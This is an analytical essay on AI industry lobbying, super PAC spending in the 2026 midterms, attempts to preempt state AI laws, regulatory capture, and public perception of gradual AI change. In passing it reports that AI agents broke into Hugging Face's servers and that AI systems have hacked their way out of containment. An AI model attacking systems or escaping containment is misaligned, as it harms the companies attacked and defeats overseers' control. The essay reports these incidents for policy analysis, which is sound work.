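Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and the chipmaker Nvidia is the world's most valuable company, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025 and by some measures has already passed $100 billion in 2026. Valuations so far above revenue depend on future growth, which a limit on AI capability would slow. If a new rule took 10% off the value of OpenAI and Anthropic alone, investors would lose about $200 billion.

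Both companies are moving towards selling shares to the public. Pension funds and index funds will probably buy them, which would give millions of voters a small financial interest in light regulation.

Debt spreads the exposure further. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. It also thought share prices looked stretched and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. These risks give finance ministries a reason to oppose any rule that might disappoint investors, even one they think has merit.

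AI also supports growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. That figure overstates how much growth depended on AI, because many of the machines were imported and, without the AI boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have helped other industries. But officials may still react to the 92% figure.

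Governments depend on the firms' models and knowledge too. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged immediate encryption upgrades after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The New York Times, the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards, but did not announce a pause. The NSA needed to know what the companies had found, which made it harder to treat them as ordinary regulated businesses.

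AI companies also depend on governments for grid connections, building permits, export licences and contracts. A company can threaten to build its data centre elsewhere, but this threat loses most of its force once the data centre is built. The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the obsolescing bargain. Governments therefore have the most leverage over a site after a company has paid for it, although the company can still move its models and invest elsewhere next time.

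### Lobbying and campaign money

Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (Issue One, 2026) reports that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent a total of $20 million from January to March.

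These sums are tiny for companies worth trillions. They are also hard to interpret, because American lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised but not the position it took. At least 99 bills in the current Congress relate to AI, and a company that lobbies on one might want it passed, weakened or blocked.

The influence that firms gain through hiring is even harder to measure. In 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board. Someone with his background brings both security expertise and contacts, and no public record shows how much each contributes.

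The largest sums went into the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI money came mainly from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports Republicans and one that supports Democrats.

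| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and political nonprofits, by late September | Over $180 million |
| Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Spending by the two networks in primaries, where parties choose candidates | $50.7 million |
| The part of that primary spending on one candidate, Alex Bores | $21.3 million |
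| Spending by Leading the Future in the general election | About $10 million |

The first figure is much larger than the second partly because groups held money back or spent it elsewhere. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. It had also funded a group supporting a candidate for governor of Florida, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

In February Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the Public First super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that the money could not go to elections. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the same nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC that supported Bores. That money may have come from other donors. Even so, such a restriction has limited force, because a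 gift that pays for a group's policy work frees its other money for elections.

The Bores race contradicts one campaigner's claim to POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Still, Axios found in July that AI safety groups were far behind the industry in overall fundraising.

### The race over Alex Bores

Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. When he ran for Congress in the 12th District, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Fortune (2026) puts the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

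Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, so Bores's defeat was less of a victory for Leading the Future than it appears. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), an observer named Calvin noticed that the group did not celebrate, and took this as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat.

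The campaign may have mattered more to people who were not in the race. State legislators elsewhere who were thinking of sponsoring a similar bill could see that it might bring $8 million of hostile advertising. If any of them dropped the idea, no election result or spending report would show it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, did not back down when the White House pressed him to abandon an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won.

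### What the November results can show

AI groups pulled back from close races before November. By 29 October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

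*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports an early count of twelve competitive races, in which the side backed by crypto or AI money lost nine. Crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners. Most of this was crypto money, including more than $64 million in Ohio. White lists about $7 million of AI spending in the nine losing races, roughly a tenth of the amount spent on the losers. Some of that came from Public First, which supports stricter rules. The count is good evidence that the crypto industry lost its largest bets, but weaker evidence about how the AI industry's spending fared.

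Supporters of regulation had several successes. Manny Rutinel, who sponsored an early state AI law in Colorado, unseated a Republican with help from pro-regulation groups. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after calling for a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is the clearest sign of public anger because they were voting on the industry itself. But a voter who worries about electricity bills or water may have no opinion on frontier safety rules.

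The candidates' results are harder to interpret. *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) notes that Democrats did very well everywhere, and that the national result was more than four points better for them than public polls had suggested. Many Republicans with AI backing would probably have lost anyway. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks' advertisements largely avoided AI, so a candidate's defeat is weak evidence of voters' views on AI policy.

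High success rates are just as misleading. When Rep. Lieu's office published its figures, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. If each of the 28 already had a 90% chance of winning, about 25 would have won without help. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same effect in the crypto industry's main network, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

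Even wins beyond that number would not show how much influence the money bought. Donors give to politicians who already agree with them, so a politician who votes a donor's way might have done so without the donation. A candidate who wins easily may still feel grateful to a donor. A reserve such as Leading the Future's $20 million can also discourage a lawmaker without being spent, and the accounts would not show that effect.

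Spending records can show who is trying to influence policy, how hard, and when they change tactics. To judge whether they succeed, researchers need to follow the text of particular bills and compare what each company requested with what lawmakers changed. Researchers can do this at least roughly for the long fight over state laws.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

Above all, Leading the Future's donors have wanted a single federal framework that preempts (overrides) state AI laws. They argue that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The companies had allies in the White House and among Republican leaders in Congress, but by December 2026 no such framework had become law.

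| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A provision in a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republican lawmakers circulate similar language again | No law |
| December 2025 | A presidential order creates a task force to sue states and denies some broadband funds to those with "onerous" AI laws | No court ruling by late November 2026 |
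| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
| June 2026 | A bipartisan draft bill would override state laws for three years | The same lead sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes to declare that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| November 2026 | Rep. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let states keep stricter laws | Before Congress |

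Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) covers the November 2025 attempt, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the June draft. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers most of the later steps. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

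The industry did better in Colorado. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it. Still, an expensive case against the federal government gives a state a reason to give way even if it would win.

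The position in Congress on overriding state AI laws has almost reversed. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, announced the July version of the bill with three sponsors from each party. That version would have barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. By 4 December, none of the three serious frontier AI bills overrode stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

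This fits Culpepper's account, because the industry lost ground as more voters paid attention. His account also suggests the industry could regain some ground on legal questions that its lawyers will follow but few voters will. The revised bill would cancel only those state laws that protect people less than it does, so somebody will have to decide which laws those are. Courts will also have to decide which companies count as "developers".

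Any bill imposing strict rules must also survive a possible veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so if the president opposes a bill, the companies need the support of just over a third of one chamber to block it.

### Research on regulatory capture

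*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), the main interview study of regulatory capture in American AI policy, predates the super PACs. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like and how companies might achieve it.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
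| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would leave the country with no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. The channel of influence they named most often was agenda-setting, which barely shows up in spending records. For example, a company that persuades officials to discuss voluntary testing but never licensing has gained a lot before anyone drafts a bill. The counts show how many experts named each channel, not how well it works, and 17 people cannot represent the whole field.

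Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise inside government and finding independent funding for AI research. Both would make officials less dependent on AI firms for information. Because both take years, a government that wants them in a long takeoff should start while it can still recruit people who know the technology.

In a September 2026 case study, the Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies' donations to President Trump's inauguration brought clear returns in influence over policy. The centre campaigns for limits on political spending. Its argument is weakened by the possibility that the administration would have favoured light regulation without the donations. The centre also proposes fuller disclosure, which would make future claims of this kind easier to check.

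### Companies that ask for regulation

Some AI firms ask to be regulated. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models in 2023. But by 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, was funding a campaign for light regulation. Brockman's donations are personal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, a company's public request for regulation is a poor guide to the policies its leaders will later fund.

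Anthropic's behavior is harder to interpret, and two readings are common. One is that its leaders sincerely fear the technology and want rules that bind everyone, including themselves. The other is that, as a leading company, it wants rules that it can easily meet and its rivals cannot, or a mild federal law that prevents a strict one.

A sincere company should accept rules that burden it more than they burden its rivals, and should keep supporting them when they have a real chance of passing. Anthropic's gift to a group that opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards is evidence of sincerity, since such a freeze would have spared Anthropic some regulation. Amodei's proposed waiting period is also evidence, since it could hold back Anthropic itself.

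A draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers supports the second. After Politico published the draft in October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic may have been cautiously seeking something Congress would pass, but the FRONTIER Act already had Republican sponsors, so a stronger bill may also have had a chance. In his November essay, Amodei asked for more than the draft had, perhaps because of the criticism or because METR's findings had made the danger look closer.

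Both motives are probably at work. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this mixture with Sunday bans on alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans removed their legal competitors. A law with such mixed support can still be good, and lawmakers can judge its text without deciding who was sincere.

The SAFE AI Act would test Anthropic's position better than its essays or donations do. If Anthropic supports the bill's embedded evaluators and capability limits in detail while Congress is negotiating them, the case that its position is sincere becomes much stronger. Endorsing the bill in public while its lobbyists ask for exemptions would instead greatly strengthen the case for capture.

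## Whether laws on present harms crowd out catastrophic risk

Legislatures might neglect catastrophic risk because of pressure from AI firms, but also because lawmakers have limited time and AI is already hurting people who can come to a hearing and describe what happened to them. Some writers on AI risk fear that laws to protect these people will crowd out laws against larger dangers. Others fear that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from people who need help now.

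### Two opposite worries

Laws on present harms might crowd out catastrophic risk because lawmakers can hear from people those harms have already affected, while an AI takeover has no victims yet. A committee can take testimony from a woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI), or from the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after talking to a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner.

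Laws on present harms could crowd out laws on catastrophic risk by using up committee time and staff, by letting legislators tell voters that they have dealt with AI, or by establishing definitions that miss later dangers. For example, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, exempts customer service bots and voice assistants. That is reasonable in a law to protect lonely teenagers, but a later safety law that used the same definition would not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The first draft of the EU AI Act had a similar gap for general-purpose models.

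Critics have argued since at least 2016 that concern about catastrophic risk distracts from AI's present harms. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Some critics add that the focus on distant dangers suits technology companies.

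Both worries depend on the assumption that attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. Researchers can test parts of that assumption with legislative records and experiments.

### What legislatures enacted in 2025 and 2026

*State Technology Policy Report 2025*, from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counts 159 AI laws enacted by American states in 2025 (Babwah Brennen, Mohammed et al., 2025). Totals depend on what counts as an AI law. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 150 for the same year, while a Vanderbilt University database already had 219 by August (Consumer Federation of America, 2025).

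MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) sorts 136 laws by what they do. MultiState, which tracks legislation for clients, defines AI laws broadly, including those on facial recognition and self-driving cars.

| What the law does | Laws enacted by 21 November 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 | 48% |
| Puts duties on private developers or users of AI | 26 | 19% |
| Puts duties only on public bodies that use AI | 19 | 14% |
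| Creates no duties, for example by setting up a study group | 26 | 19% |

States enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, including 67 on deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Only two of the 144 (about 1.4%), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, regulate the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026. Fourteen regulate companion chatbots. None is a full frontier safety law, although Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers. Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier bill, which later became law. By October, AEI counted three states with frontier safety laws.

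Stanford HAI counts 25 federal AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) finds only one federal law from 2023 to 2025 with implications for private AI developers, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Congress has passed no law on frontier safety.

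### Why the counts do not prove crowding out

These figures show that legislators pass many more laws on present harms than on catastrophic risk, but they don't show what legislators would have done otherwise. Without the 67 deepfake laws, they might have spent the time on roads or schools. A count also gives a short ban on one kind of image the same weight as a law that regulates every frontier developer, and Stanford HAI warns that a single major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

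California and New York enacted both the first companion-chatbot laws and the first frontier safety laws, all in 2025, and California passed more AI laws that year than any other state. This is evidence against strong crowding out, which would have led the states busiest with present harms to do the least about frontier risk. Large states have more legislative staff, which may let them do both. Maryland, Virginia and Utah have each passed more than 20 AI laws since 2016 but no frontier safety law, so regulating present harms does not reliably lead to frontier regulation either.

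Frontier bills were also rare from the start. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) covers 210 bills affecting industry, of which 2.9% (about six or seven) address frontier or foundation models. Two frontier bills became law that year, while only about 12% of all the AI bills that MultiState tracked did. The numbers are too small to prove much, but frontier bills don't appear to have been less likely to pass than other AI bills. Any crowding out probably happened earlier, when legislators chose which bills to write.

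Federal pressure may also explain those choices. President Trump's December 2025 order exempted state laws on child safety and data centres from its threats. Babwah Brennen thinks this may have steered states towards those subjects, though he expects that both would have attracted attention anyway. But in the earlier report, he and his colleagues found that the push for a federal moratorium on state AI laws seemed to have encouraged several Democratic-led states to act, including New York with the RAISE Act.

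Some present harms attract fewer laws than others. Every comprehensive bill on algorithmic discrimination failed in 2025, and Colorado cut back its existing law in 2026. A job applicant rejected by biased software may never learn that software was the reason, and a law against such bias imposes costs on thousands of employers and lenders. Legislators therefore seem more likely to act when victims know they have been harmed and few voters oppose the remedy. Catastrophic risk lacks such victims, so it would be at a disadvantage even if legislators had no present harms, such as deepfakes, to address.

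### Testing the distraction worry on the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on the distraction worry. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

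Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing. In the later studies, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter.

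The table shows how ratings changed after people read headlines about existential threats. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the changes for those harms should be negative.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
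| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

Only one of these results fits the worry about distraction, and it did not appear again in the larger third study. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none of the effects were real.

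*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from these experiments that the distraction claim is simply untrue, which is more than they show. The experiments show that a few headlines do not make members of the public less worried about immediate harms soon afterwards. They did not test legislators, journalists or funders. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a committee chair with ten hearing days has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open questions about institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

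The published regressions also mostly measure the effect of headlines about existential risk. To test crowding out, researchers would need to measure whether reading about deepfakes or chatbots reduces people's support for rules on frontier AI, and whether hearing that a state has just passed a chatbot law makes them think AI is under control. They could run the same experiment on state legislators and their staff, asking them to divide a fixed number of hearing days among bills.

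Participants in the third study thought AI was much more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, so legislators who pass deepfake laws first may simply be following their voters.

### When present-harm laws build useful tools

A law on present harms can prepare a government for larger risks if it creates powers or skills that officials can use again. For example, California's liability law AB 316 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies both to a faulty chatbot and to an agent that attacks a company without being told to. The victim would still have to prove the rest of the case.

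People who learn to audit AI products under laws on present harms could also later audit frontier developers. One California bill in 2026 proposed risk assessments before companion chatbots are released. By mid-September, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). But checking how a finished chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager is poor preparation for finding out what an unreleased model is doing inside a company.

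Some laws on present harms address gradual disempowerment more directly than the frontier laws do, because they keep a person involved in decisions, at least formally. Texas forbids automated systems from making adverse decisions when insurers review medical treatment. Nevada bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency. In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 947, which was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September. It would prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers.

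Many other laws create nothing that could be reused for catastrophic risk. Telling users that a chatbot is not human gives officials no information about the model behind it, and requiring the removal of fake images does not require anyone to test a model. Few states are building expertise either. In the Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 figures, task forces account for 7.5% of bills and regulatory agencies for 0.8%. A task force may disband after writing its report, whereas an agency with permanent staff would still be there when the next danger appeared.

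Legislators can easily write laws on present harms in ways that make regulators more likely to reuse them for catastrophic risk. A chatbot law could give the regulator power to demand a developer's internal test results, or money to hire technical staff, while its safety duties still apply only to chatbots.

### Proposals to bridge the two camps

Researchers began trying to reconcile the two camps before most of these laws existed. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they unite around their common interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the camps' concerns are connected. They wrote that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies because these could shape later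 outcomes, and that people working on current harms could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a way to cooperate without settling the argument. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Such agreements suit cases where a practical problem is urgent and the deeper dispute is unlikely to end soon. One precedent they cite is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

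They suggested four areas for such agreements:

- norms for publishing AI research that people could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation
- protection of citizens from hidden manipulation by those who control AI systems

For example, one person might support a rule on disinformation to protect next year's election, while another might support the same rule so that society can recognize a catastrophe in time.

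Stix and Maas also warned against treating attention as a fixed quantity to fight over, because policymakers may come to see quarrelling experts as just more interest groups. They contrasted a public feud that divided nanotechnology researchers in 2003 with scientists' agreement on concrete goals, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. These few chosen cases make it plausible that quarrelling weakens experts' influence on policy, but they cannot show how often unity works.

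Stix and Maas acknowledge that the proposal has limits. An agreement may break down when AI changes, and acting early may cut short a discussion that would have produced a better policy. The parties may also agree only on a vague principle such as "responsible AI", which doesn't commit them to anything. Stix and Maas therefore recommend agreeing on specific measures.

People focused on present harms have a strong objection about enforcement. Butterick, a lawyer suing AI companies over copyright, argues in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios express fear without pointing to realistic policies. He notes that federal law already prohibits malicious software but prosecutors are not using it against AI companies, and he argues that new statutes would be an empty gesture until they do. This is a good reason to fund enforcement, but existing criminal law does not give officials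 access to a model before it causes harm. Butterick himself argues that an AI investigator modeled on air-crash investigators would have little influence without a regulator to impose safety rules.

People worried about catastrophe can object that a shared agenda will contain only what both camps want. It might leave out embedded evaluators and limits on automated AI research, although these matter most if superhuman AI research arrives in 2027. Cooperation is also hard with people who think AI that capable is impossible. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, quotes four left-leaning American publications that describe language models as little more than predictors of words or patterns, and argues that this view has kept much of the left out of the debate. An incompletely theorized agreement does not require these skeptics to change their minds, but it can cover only measures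 that also make sense for today's systems, so each camp would still have to campaign separately for the rest.

### Whether the 2026 incidents changed the balance

The attacks by AI agents that companies began disclosing in July 2026 gave the catastrophic-risk camp identifiable victims, which it had lacked. They also fit both camps' concerns, because breaking into Hugging Face's servers was a present harm and a sign of what less controllable agents might do. Butterick accepts that AI systems can hack their way out of containment, because they already have, but doubts that they could design a supervirus.

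The incidents have not yet visibly changed the mix of enacted laws. Illinois legislators passed their frontier bill before the July disclosures, and most state legislatures had finished their sessions by then. Congress had three serious frontier bills by early December, but METR's findings and the midterm elections also influenced that debate, so the bills are weak evidence of the incidents' effect.

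State legislatures will provide a better test in 2027. Researchers could compare how often sponsors of the 2025 and 2026 chatbot and deepfake laws take up frontier bills with how often similar colleagues do. A lower rate among the sponsors would support the crowding-out worry, while a higher rate could mean that work on present harms may be preparing lawmakers to regulate frontier AI.

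## Whether people notice and respond to gradual change

Lawmakers respond mainly to dangers that they or their voters have noticed, and gradual change can be hard to notice. Americans' concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, then stayed level for three years while AI improved greatly. Support for regulation was somewhat higher in October 2026 than ten months earlier, but people still ranked AI below inflation and the economy.

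### The fire-alarm argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people who propose waiting for a clear sign that AGI is close before preparing for it will not get one. He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room.

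| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| One student and two actors who pretended not to care | 10% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

In the other five groups, no one reported the smoke even when it made them cough. If each of the three students had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of groups.

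Yudkowsky's explanation is that people do not want to look frightened, so they try to look calm while checking how others react, and everyone sees only calm faces. Most fire alarms are false, and smoke is better evidence of fire, but people can leave when an alarm sounds without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

He expects no AI advance to have this effect, because people can always argue about what it means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could reasonably conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts are also poor judges of how close an advance is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. AI researchers always work at the limit of their tools, so their work feels difficult however close they are to AGI.

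The signs so far have been open to dispute. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of an event that could serve as an alarm if people agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, but forecasters still disagree by more than two decades about when AI will outperform professionals.

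### Concern can build without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. Usually one person mentions smelling smoke, another agrees, and somebody goes to look. Public concern about the ozone layer and biologists' concern about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms grew in much the same way, without needing a single event to convince everyone.

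Grace also questions whether fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She notes that Latané and Darley themselves favoured a different explanation, that other people's calm makes the smoke seem harmless. If they are right, better evidence of danger could help even without a moment that makes fear socially acceptable.

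Bystanders are not always passive. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings from several countries, which found that bystanders usually step in during real aggressive conflicts and that someone is more likely to help when more people are present. But a fight is easy to recognize, while AI risk is more ambiguous, like the smoke, because people disagree about whether there is an emergency at all.

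Events in 2026 support part of each view. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July letter on pacing, and several company leaders backed a slowdown in September, so people did act without general agreement. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage. The gradual process Grace describes is clearly happening, but she admits it may be too slow for the danger.

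### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

People may also stop noticing a change because they compare the present with the recent past. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how fast this happens with weather. They collected 2.18 billion posts by 12.8 million Twitter users in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county and week, and compared local temperatures with those of 1981–1990.

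People posted more about the weather when cold weather was colder than usual or hot, humid weather was hotter than usual. The effect faded with repetition. When a county had been about 3°C colder than its old average for more than five years in a row, people no longer posted more about the cold. Unusual heat seemed to become unremarkable even sooner, though that estimate is less precise.

Extreme temperatures still made people's other posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure. Moore and colleagues conclude that people's expectations had changed but that people had not adapted much to the weather itself.

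Their model of what people regard as normal is a weighted average of temperatures from two to eight years earlier. The change that people notice in year *y* is then

*noticed change* = *T*(*y*) − [*w*₂*T*(*y*−2) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y*−8)]

Here *T* is the temperature in a given year, and the weights *w* add up to one. Suppose a place warms by 0.05°C every year and all seven weights are equal. The comparison years are, on average, five years in the past, so the current year always seems 0.25°C warmer than normal, even after 60 years, when the place has warmed by 3°C. In climate simulations with high emissions, Moore and colleagues found that Americans would regard 26% of years this century as cooler than normal.

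The five-year figure may not apply to AI. If METR's slower growth rate continued, people who compared AI agents with those of five years earlier would see them complete software tasks about 380 times as long, which would be hard to overlook. But if people reset their expectations every four months, they would see an increase of about 50% each time. To know which case is closer to reality, researchers would have to measure how quickly people get used to AI.

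The kind of change matters too. Moore and colleagues studied average temperatures and suggest that people may be less likely to get used to storms, floods and wildfires. An attack by AI agents is more like a storm, while the slow replacement of human decision-makers is more like a rise in average temperature.

The way a trend is displayed can also affect how large it seems. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a graph of a town's temperature and others a chart of whether its lake had frozen each year. The trends in the two sets of data were equally strong. The experiments had 799 participants, according to the preprint.

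*Informing the Boiling Frog* reports that, compared with people who saw the temperature graph, those who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more and the temperature had changed more. The results were similar with real lake and temperature data.

The lake chart made the change more noticeable, but it may not have given people a more accurate impression. The Daily Climate's *New study finds simple visuals can cut through climate change apathy* notes that such charts can leave out some of the data's complexity. And people who think a town has changed a lot may not support a costly policy.

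### Normalization of deviance

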